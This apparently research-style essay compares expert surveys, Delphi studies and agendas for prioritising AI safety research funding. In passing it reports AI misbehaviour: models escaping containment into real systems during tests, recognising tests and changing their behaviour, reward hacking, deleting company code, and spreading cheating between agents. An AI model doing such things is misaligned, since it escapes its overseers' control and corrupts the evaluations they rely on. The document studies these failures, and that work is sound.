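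The evidence makes it likely that progress at Anthropic has sped up and that AI is part of the reason, but 80% is a guess. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the report is strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. Erdil doubts the feedback loop for a similar reason, and thinks the evidence is too weak to expect it within three years.

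### What automated research does to a priority list

Faster AI research brings the critical date closer, which favours quick projects, but it might also help slow safety projects finish sooner. Suppose AI assistance raises project B's chances of being ready within 2, 5 and 10 years to 20%, 50% and 80%. B would score 2.1 on the 60/30/10 weights, while project A would score only 2.0 even if it were certain to be ready by all three dates.

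This works only if AI speeds up safety research about as much as research on making AI more capable. Say the critical systems would arrive in five years at the normal pace. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the systems arrive in two and a half years, and safety researchers still get five years' worth of work done. If safety research is only 1.2 times as fast, they get three years' worth done in that time.

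For now, the smaller speed-up seems more likely for projects like B, because METR's estimate covers clearly specified tasks and nobody has a clear test of whether a method has found a model's real aims. A monitor like A is easier to improve automatically, because researchers can plant bad behaviour and count how often the monitor catches it. Ord told Wiblin that much depends on whether progress needs many small improvements or rare creative ideas. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so such ideas may be within its reach, but a computer can check a proof, and projects like B have no comparable check.

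Automation also affects which work a funder should postpone. Forethought argues that once AI can do a job, anyone with enough money can hire as many equally skilled AI workers as they like. Paying people to do that job slowly now would then be poor value, and some of the budget might do more good later. Work on making automated researchers trustworthy has to be done sooner, because people will need a way to check AI-written safety research before they rely on it. A panel that scores topics on importance alone could easily rank this work below the more ambitious problems that automated researchers might help solve.

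Relying on AI to do the work later is risky, though. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of success. Forethought expects that if full automation came by the end of 2027, people would have only limited time to use AI workers before superintelligence arrived.

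### Scans that look 5 to 20 years ahead

Most scans look 5 to 20 years ahead, which from late 2026 means roughly 2031 to 2046. That whole period comes after AI has taken over AI research if the AI Futures Project is right, but ends before most of the LEAP experts agree that AGI exists if their median forecast is right. Panellists who date a scan item "in ten years" can therefore be picturing very different worlds, and the date is ambiguous unless they say what they expect AI to be doing by then.

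The scanning procedure is also slow compared with AI progress. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he expected one in 2027. A workshop that collected its scores in August and published them in December could have ranked projects using timelines that some of its panellists had abandoned by then.

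Some people change their minds more slowly. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer on a ten-level scale. But LEAP's shorter-range forecasts show how quickly an estimate can go out of date. In spring 2026, its experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

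Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so organisers may find it increasingly hard to get the measurements they need to keep their weights current.

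## Surveys that rank AI risks and safety research

A funder with no time to organise a panel could start from existing rankings. In one large study, experts scored a fixed list of 105 areas of AI safety research. This is almost exactly the funder's question, but so few experts responded that the order of the top areas means little. Many more responded to another large study, which had them score a fixed list of 24 risks from AI, but knowing which risks are worst doesn't settle which research to fund.

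### What $10 million would achieve

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) set out to rank areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They listed 105 areas in 20 categories, taken largely from a recent review of open problems with language models, and revised the list after talking to about 15 experts. They excluded governance research.

They invited 515 researchers, mainly the first authors of papers on each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent picked the categories they knew about and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

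- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra money over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements".

Multiplying the average importance by the average tractability gives what O'Brien and colleagues call an area's promise, with a maximum of 25. These are the top ten, with the number of ratings in brackets:

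| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2. Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3. Testing whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4. Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
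| 5. Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6. Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7. Measuring systems of many agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8. Securing systems of many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9. Estimating cyber threats from advanced models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10. Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

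Multiplying the ratings is sensible, because funding research does little good if the problem is trivial or if the research makes no progress on a serious one. But the ratings measure how strongly people agree, not how much harm the research would prevent. Someone certain that research in one area would prevent an accident killing 200 people should give it a 5, and so should someone certain that research in another would prevent human extinction. A funder who cares most about the largest risks can't use the scores to distinguish between these two areas.

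Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms rather than removing their causes. The wording of the tractability question probably raised their rankings. A team can build a test for hacking ability in two years and show that it works, while a team trying to change a model's goals may have no measurable results by then. Tests reduce harm only if someone acts on the results.

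Respondents weren't asked how much money each area already had. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that dangerous-capability testing is short of funds, partly because five of the 31 respondents who favoured such approaches named a lack of funding for top talent as the main obstacle. That is thin evidence, and they also note that the funder Open Philanthropy had already given $25 million for realistic tests of AI agents. The extra $10 million might still be useful, but a funder would have to check who else was paying.

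### First place on three ratings

The area in first place got its perfect importance score from only three people. If a fourth had given it a 3, its importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise to 4.5 × 4.25 = 19.13, level with the area in fifth place. Even a 4, which means "agree", would have lowered its promise to 20.19 and put it just behind chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing, at 20.22.

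The survey's 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area. Eight of the top 15 areas had only three or four importance ratings.

The order remains uncertain even with more ratings. Agent monitoring, ranked fourth, received nine ratings on each question, and the raters agreed unusually closely. If errors in the two averages are independent, the published variances of 0.50 and 0.44 imply a rough 95% interval of 16.9 to 22.5 for its promise score. That range includes the scores ranked first through sixteenth.

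The bottom of the list looks steadier than the top. If one more person had given the top-ranked area the lowest score, 1, on both questions, it would have dropped to 31st. The last-ranked area, a branch of deep-learning theory, also had three ratings, but an extra person giving it the highest score, 5, on both questions would have raised it only from 76th to 72nd. This fits the evidence from grant review, where experts could pick out weak proposals but struggled to rank good ones.

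O'Brien and colleagues also seem to have made a mistake in compiling the top 15. They say they kept only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but the areas in 11th and 12th place have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Under that rule, research on communication between agents and on aligning AI with diverse values, which ranked 16th and 19th, would have taken their places. Funders would do better to read the full table in the appendix than the top 15.

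### Different judges for different areas

Respondents rated only categories they said they knew. This avoids asking a hardware specialist about model psychology, but hardware specialists then scored hardware and interpretability researchers scored interpretability, so a difference between the two scores may only reflect one group rating more generously.

Slightly more generous scoring would move an area many places up the ranking. An area that scores 4 on both questions has a promise of 16, which was enough for 19th place. If its judges had each added half a point to both scores, its promise would have been 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, enough for second place. Horizon-scan organisers can correct for generous scorers by converting each panellist's scores to ranks, because every panellist scores the whole list. In this survey, the typical respondent rated about ten areas from the categories they had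 chosen, so converting scores to ranks would also remove real differences between fields.

Respondents also had a reason to rate areas highly. Many of the researchers invited had written one of the papers that defined an area, and some presumably needed funding for more work on it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check for this bias because the survey was anonymous. 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal. But the result isn't surprising, because researchers would probably find something worth $10 million in their own specialities.

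Still, some respondents gave low ratings to research in categories they knew. Two areas of deep-learning theory averaged only 2 for importance among people who had chosen that category as one they knew, though each average came from just three ratings.

### Important but hard to advance

O'Brien and colleagues list separately the areas that scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability:

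| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control for models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Secure supply chains for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| How language models reason internally | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Secure, isolated computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
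| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Training strong models with help from weaker ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Six of the nine areas involve security, and most of these would need expensive engineering on working systems. The third area is also on the list of the 15 most promising, so the same report describes it both as a promising use of $10 million and as too hard to advance much with that sum.

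The report recommends coordinated AI security programmes of more than $10 million, lasting two to five years. The ratings don't directly support this recommendation, though it may be good advice. Respondents said only that they doubted $10 million over two years would be enough. Some may have thought that $100 million would solve the problem, and others that more money wouldn't help. To find out, a funder with a large budget would have to ask again about a larger sum.

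### Agreement between respondents

The appendix also shows where respondents agreed and disagreed, using the variance of their ratings. It averages the variances for importance and tractability:

| Most agreement | Variance | Most disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 0.29 | Verifiable and robust AI designs | 2.80 |
| Securing systems of many agents | 0.34 | Tracing features and circuits inside models | 2.56 |
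| Checking that interpretability methods work | 0.44 | Data-centre security | 2.21 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 0.47 | Making hardware tamper-proof | 1.95 |

The five areas with the most agreement are all in the top 15. That is partly because scores can't go above 5, which leaves less room for disagreement when the average is high. But a variance of 0.3 or 0.4 is low even for those averages, so the agreement seems real.

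The disagreements may be more useful to a funder. For example, verifiable designs, which are AI systems built so that someone can prove they are safe, averaged 3.92 for importance with a variance of 2.63 across 12 ratings. Eight 5s, three 2s and a 1 would produce those figures. Respondents may have split between enthusiasts and people who thought the area was hopeless, even though its overall rank of 45th makes it look mediocre. A funder could ask both sides for their reasons before rejecting it. The survey collected comments about each area, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest follow-up workshops to understand people's reasons better.

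### A Delphi of 272 experts on AI risks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative published its Delphi study on AI risks in June 2026. The organisers recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had made at least three substantial research contributions. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them.

Panellists considered 24 risks, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI systems pursuing their own goals. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people were qualified to judge each risk. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

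They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. This table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for some of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
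| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% |
| False information | 13% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability above 10%. If those 18 were independent, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. The organisers warn against combining the risks this way, since one disaster could count under several headings.

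The panel also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. It judged users and the public most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible. It rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. Peter Slattery, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". These ratings would be more useful to a government writing rules than to someone choosing research projects.

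### What the severity score hides

The organisers rank the risks by average severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that they give negligible harm 1 point, minor 2, substantial 3, severe 4 and catastrophic 5, then weight each score by the probability of that level of harm. A risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% scores 2.55.

This treats each step up the scale as equally large, though the step from substantial to severe can mean going from 99 deaths to hundreds of thousands. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, which in deaths means 1 to 99, so it scores 3. Another has a 40% chance of killing more than 1 million people and otherwise does negligible harm, so it scores (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 5) = 2.6. The second risk ranks lower, even though it would kill at least 400,000 people on average.

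The real results show a milder version of this. Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 3.49, close to the 3.44 for false information, but the panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe and false information 13%. A funder worried mainly about catastrophes should use the probabilities rather than the averages.

The levels are also rough. The threshold for catastrophe implies that $100,000 in losses is as bad as one death. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that each year. This left a gap between the levels, so a loss of $50 billion counts as neither severe nor catastrophic.

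### How much the experts agreed

For vulnerability and responsibility, the organisers counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They also required a minimum share of ratings to match the median exactly, but the published methods list this share as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another. They set no consensus rule for severity and reported the spread of answers instead.

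Panellists agreed most about extreme cases. They met the rule for agreement on 81% of the combinations of risk and group with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". On severity, they disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. Estimates were especially uncertain for risks with no track record, such as AI pursuing its own goals.

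New evidence might settle some of these disagreements, such as how exposed banks are to AI-generated fraud. More data won't resolve whether cloud-computing companies should be held responsible for what their customers' AI agents do, because that is partly a question of values.

The panel's priorities also changed with the question. All 272 people saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5%. The top share was only about twice the 12.5% each risk would have got if everyone had picked three at random. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. The concern question let people choose risks outside their own expertise, which may explain part of the gap.

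### Movement between rounds

A Delphi's later rounds are useful only if people change their answers for good reasons, but the published results don't appear to show how much these panellists changed theirs. The interactive charts of severity and concern in MIT's *Delphi findings* compare risks and scenarios but not rounds, and the severity chart uses only third-round data.

Even with those figures, small changes would be hard to interpret. The organisers filled in each person's earlier answers to save time, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Large changes wouldn't necessarily mean the answers had become more accurate, since people in McGregor's experiment with Communist Party membership converged on a wrong answer.

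The feedback in this study could also have influenced panellists' answers. The organisers showed them charts, other panellists' comments and summaries written by AI. In the summary for the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, panellists read that "skepticism dominates" about whether pragmatic measures would be enough. The summary appeared above a list of 12 comments, although 125 panellists had claimed expertise in that risk. It may have represented those comments fairly, but nobody knows whether the other panellists agreed with them. Publishing the first-round answers next to the final ones would show whether opinion moved towards the summaries.

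### Are the probabilities believable?

The organisers list several reasons for caution. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a good record, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. Of the 826 experts the organisers invited through channels they could track, 163 completed the survey. Other participants came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. Only nine people said they worked for a leading AI company.

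The organisers say their figures broadly match those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which is loose enough to allow a true figure of 2% where the panel said 20%.

In response to Slattery's (2026) forum post announcing the results, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause and not just AI. The objection is serious because false information, inequality and cyberattacks would all do damage without AI, and people may blame AI for harm that would have happened anyway. A panellist made a similar point about a medical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and delays their transplants. Its harm depends on what doctors would otherwise use, which might be an expensive test that many of those patients never receive. The study didn't ask panellists to estimate harm in a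 world without AI, so a funder can't tell how much of the estimated harm AI research could prevent.

### Severe risks are not research priorities

For a funder, the study's most important limit is that it can't show which measures would help, whether they already exist, or what they would cost. Pragmatic mitigations reduced the average severity rating of every risk by about half a point or slightly less. But the organisers neither listed specific measures nor asked which ones work, so one panellist could have imagined tougher laws and another better software.

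The size of the improvement isn't a reliable guide to tractability either. The chance of catastrophe fell by 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, but this was a relative fall of about 45% for the first and about 59% for the second. The organisers say a large fall could mean that a risk is easier to reduce, that people are already working on it, or that it started higher and had further to fall.

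The research survey comes closer to answering the funder's question because it names areas that a grant could pay for and states a budget. Some of its top areas match the Delphi's severe risks, which include weapons and cyberattacks. Tests for weapons dangers ranked second in the survey, and tests for hacking ability ranked fifth. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though many people in both studies had probably read the same papers.

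For other risks, the two studies can't be combined. The Delphi ranked competition between developers second for severity, but O'Brien and colleagues covered only technical research. They included methods for limiting the concentration of power, which the Delphi also placed among the five most severe risks, but too few people rated this area for it to get a score. A funder who looked only at the ranking could easily mistake the missing score for a low one.

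The same thing happened to 29 of the 105 areas, including everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Testing how well AI can do AI research was also left out of the ranking. In November 2026, evidence on that subject led forecasters to bring their timelines forward, so its absence should not be taken as a measure of its value.

### Items nobody put on the list

Respondents to the research survey named 16 areas that were not on the list of 105. Nobody rated these areas, so one of them could deserve more money than anything in the top ten, and there may be others that no respondent thought of.

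O'Brien and colleagues took most of the areas in their survey from published research, then invited the people who had written that research. A problem that nobody had yet written about was therefore unlikely to appear on the list, and working on it would not have earned anyone an invitation. The list was also becoming outdated by the time they published it in May 2025, when they noted that models which reason at length before answering had already created new problems.

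The Delphi's list had a similar weakness. Its 24 risks came from a taxonomy that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The organisers therefore probably didn't miss a well-known danger, but they could include a new one only if it fitted an existing category. The weapons and cyberattacks category, for instance, includes both a state building autonomous weapons and one person misusing a chatbot. A new danger of this kind might raise the category's score, but readers couldn't tell from the score what the danger was.

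A survey can list a risk but rate it on a scale that doesn't fit. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale measured harm to people and institutions. Panellists interpreted the question in different ways, and the organisers warn that the risk's low rating doesn't mean the panel thought it unimportant.

With more respondents, the scores on a fixed list would be more precise, and three people could no longer decide which area ranks first. But the 16 areas missing from the list would still have no scores, even if 5,000 people had rated the 105 areas on it.

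## Expert meetings and research agendas, and how their lists aged

O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers to score a list that somebody else had written. Singapore hosted two of the largest expert meetings in AI safety, in April 2025 and May 2026, where participants helped to write the lists but nobody scored them. A funder cannot tell from either list which topic should come first. But the second list revises the first, so comparing them shows how quickly research priorities can go out of date. Agendas from 2016 and 2021 show how priorities age over a longer period.

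### How Singapore's organisers produced their lists

A committee of eight drafted the first list before the participants met. According to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the committee started from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and from at least 13 other agendas and frameworks, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It sent the draft to all participants, took comments in writing and in person, and revised the text several times to reach points of broad agreement. In 2026 the organisers followed much the same process, starting from the 2025 text.

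The Singapore meeting didn't use a horizon scan's private nomination and scoring, so anyone who thought a topic was overrated had to object to a draft by some of the best-known people in the field, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Asking for an extra paragraph is much easier than asking colleagues to delete theirs, so documents written this way probably tend to grow. They also don't show how much support each topic has, so a topic that everybody considers urgent can look the same as one that nobody minded including.

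Singapore AISI reports a high level of agreement on priorities in 2026, but admits that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. Both can be true if contributors agreed on what belonged on the list but not on the order.

The 2026 report does give some help with choosing. It sorts the research into seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety, and picks out five directions that matter in all of them:

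- agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk
- secure facilities where outsiders can test companies' models
- better safety management inside organisations
- shared reporting of incidents
- hardware that can prove a company or government is keeping its commitments

A funder who can't decide which risk is worst could reasonably start there. But a topic that helps a little in seven areas may do less good than one that solves a single serious problem.

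For sexual images of children, the report also describes the science as comparatively mature and identifies slow adoption and the lack of common standards, rather than a lack of research, as the main obstacles. A severity ranking would put this harm near the top and might lead a funder to pay for more research, when the money would probably do more good getting companies to use existing tools.

Both Singapore reports mark "areas of mutual interest", where rivals could share results without losing much. One example is a filter that removes bioweapon instructions from training data, which no developer gains from keeping to itself. Horizon scans don't usually include this criterion, but it could be useful to a funder who hopes that several companies will adopt the results.

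### What changed in thirteen months

| Topic | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience (preparing society for AI failures and misuse) | One paragraph at the end | One of four main areas |
| Misuse | Spread across several sections | First in the summary's list of critical priorities |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify | Mainly a paragraph on tampering | A section of its own, and a critical priority |
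| Models that recognise tests | Brief mentions | A topic of its own, and a critical priority |
| Containment, and corrigibility (making sure people can correct a system or shut it down) | A paragraph each | No heading in the main report |

Most of the increases followed events that had already happened. Singapore AISI explains that resilience became a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Anthropic had reported in late 2025 that attackers were using its Claude models to automate cyberattacks. UNICEF had found that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

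Open-weight models rose in priority because they were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. The two reports suggest slight progress. In 2025, a few dozen steps of extra training could often undo the safeguards, while in 2026 the best methods withstood several hundred. These figures come from different studies, and several hundred steps is still not much work for an attacker.

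The problem of models recognising tests became serious enough to undermine the tests. When the testing group Apollo Research examined Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. These were so frequent that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. A funder who had followed the 2025 list and paid for more of the usual tests might have learned much less from them than expected.

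Some of the change comes from moving topics between categories. Tracking how people use AI across society was part of "control" in 2025 and "resilience" in 2026, which makes resilience look newer than it is.

In at least one case, the list seems to have changed for the worse. The 2025 section on controlling very powerful AI had five headings, and three of them were missing from the new report, published in July 2026. One of the missing headings was containment, which the 2025 text described as getting harder as risky systems gained access to the internet. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies'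 systems during tests.

That looks like the kind of failure the deleted paragraph was about. The 2026 report still recommends "sandboxing" (limiting what an AI agent can affect), and its companion report on agents includes the ability to interrupt them. But the main report gives no reason for dropping the heading. Participants didn't score the topics, so outsiders can't tell whether the group thought containment had become less important or an editor just wanted a shorter section.

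The two lists are also weak evidence about repeatability. All eight members of the 2025 committee sat on the 14-member committee in 2026, three of the writing coordinators were the same, and the second text updated the first. Much of the overlap may exist because nobody rewrote those parts. A separate group writing a list from scratch would be a much better test.

According to the 2025 list, AI risk assessors don't widely use techniques for studying risks that haven't happened yet, such as horizon scanning and the Delphi method. The 2026 version repeats the point but no longer names the two methods.

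### What 59 AI safety leaders wanted more of

A survey from February 2026 comes closer to a vote. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed that year's attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2033.

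Respondents said whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each of several risks, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more):

| Area | Average | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power | +0.78 | 43 of 59 wanted more or much more |
| Making the future better if humanity survives | +0.51 | Support for more |
| AI systems themselves taking over | −0.14 | More if AGI comes by 2032, less if it comes later |

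The third result surprised the organisers, since misaligned AI is the field's traditional worry, but the result is too small to mean much. If the answers had a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error with 59 people would be 0.13, so −0.14 is hardly different from zero. The +0.78 for human power grabs is about six standard errors from zero and clearly reflects what these respondents thought. The split in the third row also shows that people's timelines affected their priorities, as in the example of projects A and B.

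The organisers then asked which fields most needed significantly more resources. Fifty-eight people chose up to three each from a list of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the US ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

This result is awkward for anyone planning to fund technical research. The respondents may have thought that such research was important but already well funded. In their memos for the meeting, attendees also broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money. If so, a funder may have to find or train people before a ranking of topics is much use.

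The questions were somewhat ambiguous as well. A commenter on the published results pointed out that some people may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another, while others may have imagined the whole field growing, which would let them vote for more of everything. The list of choices was also incomplete. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI and would have given it the highest score.

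### The argument about who attended and what they had read

The same commenter had two larger objections. The first was that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views, who represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The second was that the reading list included memos by prominent people, several of which argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the survey then found support for the same thing. The commenter argued that calling the result a consensus of leaders would mostly draw more attention to views that were already prominent.

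An organiser accepted part of this. Some talks on the agenda stressed human takeover, as did some of the most popular memos, and some people answered after reading them. But the organisers recommended memos only at the start, and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of AI that does what its owners want did very well in those votes, while some that the organisers had recommended did less well. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but didn't have complete data.

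The votes are weak evidence against the objection, because people may vote for a memo that has just persuaded them. The organisers could check the second objection by comparing answers given before the memos came out with answers given afterwards. If support for work on human takeover was about as high in the earlier answers, the reading list probably made little difference.

Selection is a harder problem to solve. Another commenter named five groups with other views on existential risk, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause. One attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The commenter suggested checking whether the hosts had invited each group's strongest critics, which seems a better test than counting affiliations, since academics who agree with the hosts don't add much diversity.

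The survey and the second Singapore meeting were only three months apart but emphasised very different things. The summit's attendees most wanted work on people using AI to seize power, a danger that the Singapore list barely mentions. Much of the difference arises because Singapore's organisers excluded policy research. A funder who read only one of the results would probably not notice what it left out.

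### A Cambridge project with no published list

A decade earlier, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge had planned a project much closer to a real horizon scan. It aimed to map possible breakthroughs in AI and their social consequences so that researchers could decide what to study next. CFI reasoned that ways of controlling an AI system would depend on how the system worked and when it arrived.

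The project differed from standard scanning in two ways. Its researchers would look for the subjects people disagreed about most and try to resolve the disagreements by talking to AI sceptics. They would also bring in historians, ecologists, lawyers and industry representatives, among others. Both ideas seem good, particularly the first, since an ordinary scan hides disagreements by averaging them.

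The project had a leader from 2016 to 2019, but CFI's account of it lists no results. CFI says only that the scanning informs its other research, mainly on value alignment and on trust and transparency. That may well be true, but without a dated list of the breakthroughs the project expected, nobody can check which ones it foresaw. Even a short list published in 2017 would now be among the most useful tests of whether scanning works for AI.

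### Two older agendas against the problems of 2026

Research agendas at least leave a public record. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, used the example of a cleaning robot to explain five problems:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot does damage while pursuing its goal.
- **Reward hacking:** it finds a way to get a high score without doing the job.
- **Scalable oversight:** people can't afford to check often enough everything they care about.
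- **Safe exploration:** it tries something disastrous while learning, such as putting its mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it behaves badly in surroundings unlike those it trained in.

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed four areas instead: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering AI systems) and systemic safety (reducing the hazards of deploying them).

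The table compares both agendas with 11 problems that had appeared by late 2026. Nine come from Singapore AISI's account of recent developments. The other two are the break-ins during tests and the spread of cheating from one AI agent to another, a finding Sumer Vaid published in November 2026. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

The author chose the problems and did the scoring. A problem is "named" if one of the agenda's headline items describes it closely enough that a reader could have recognised it when it happened, "broad" if it only fits under a general or loosely related heading, and "missing" otherwise. Topics that appear only in an agenda's detailed text get no credit.

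| Problem by late 2026 | 2016 agenda | 2021 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Models find loopholes in tests | Named (reward hacking) | Broad (alignment) |
| An AI agent deletes a company's code | Named (side effects) | Broad (alignment) |
| Developers use AI to oversee AI and struggle to check it | Named (scalable oversight) | Broad (monitoring) |
| Models break into real systems during tests | Broad (distributional shift) | Broad (robustness) |
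| Chatbots reinforce users' harmful beliefs | Broad (reward hacking) | Broad (alignment) |
| Users get around models' safeguards | Missing | Broad (robustness) |
| Criminals automate cyberattacks | Missing | Broad (systemic safety) |
| People make fake sexual images | Missing | Broad (systemic safety) |
| Models recognise tests and change their behaviour | Missing | Broad (monitoring) |
| Users remove safeguards from open-weight models | Missing | Missing |
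| Cheating spreads between agents | Missing | Missing |

Of the 11 problems, the 2016 agenda named three, covered two under broad headings and missed six. The 2021 agenda named none, covered nine under broad headings and missed two. The 2021 agenda therefore did better if broad headings count, with nine problems to five, but worse if only named problems do.

The strict count seems more useful to a funder. "Monitoring" is broad enough to cover almost anything that goes wrong, so Hendrycks and colleagues could hardly have missed much by listing it, although their detailed text might score better. "Reward hacking" was specific enough that researchers in 2016 knew what to look for, and it was a good choice. By 2026, loopholes had become a leading concern for people who design evaluations. In one documented case, an AI system wrote "let's hack" and then found ways to pass programming tests without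 solving the problems.

### What the agendas missed

Four of the 2016 agenda's six omissions involve people deliberately misusing AI. Amodei and colleagues excluded these from the start because they were writing about accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes their definition, which covers cases where a designer had a task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". A criminal who uses a chatbot to attack a hospital falls outside that definition because he expected the result. They therefore left misuse out by choice, not because they failed to foresee it, but a funder who treated the five problems as a full list would still have neglected misuse.

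The 2021 agenda was wider. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that it added questions about monitoring and systemic effects. Misuse could fit under these questions, even if the headline areas didn't mention it.

The other two omissions are more interesting because both could count as accidents. A model can only behave differently in a test if it can tell that it is in one, and cheating can only spread if many agents work together. The 2016 example was a single robot that showed no sign of knowing who was watching. Both omissions seem to come from that picture of AI, and a longer list based on the same picture might not have helped. The 2026 Singapore list does better on the second problem, since it included the risks of cascading failures and undesirable collusion between agents a few months before Vaid's results came out.

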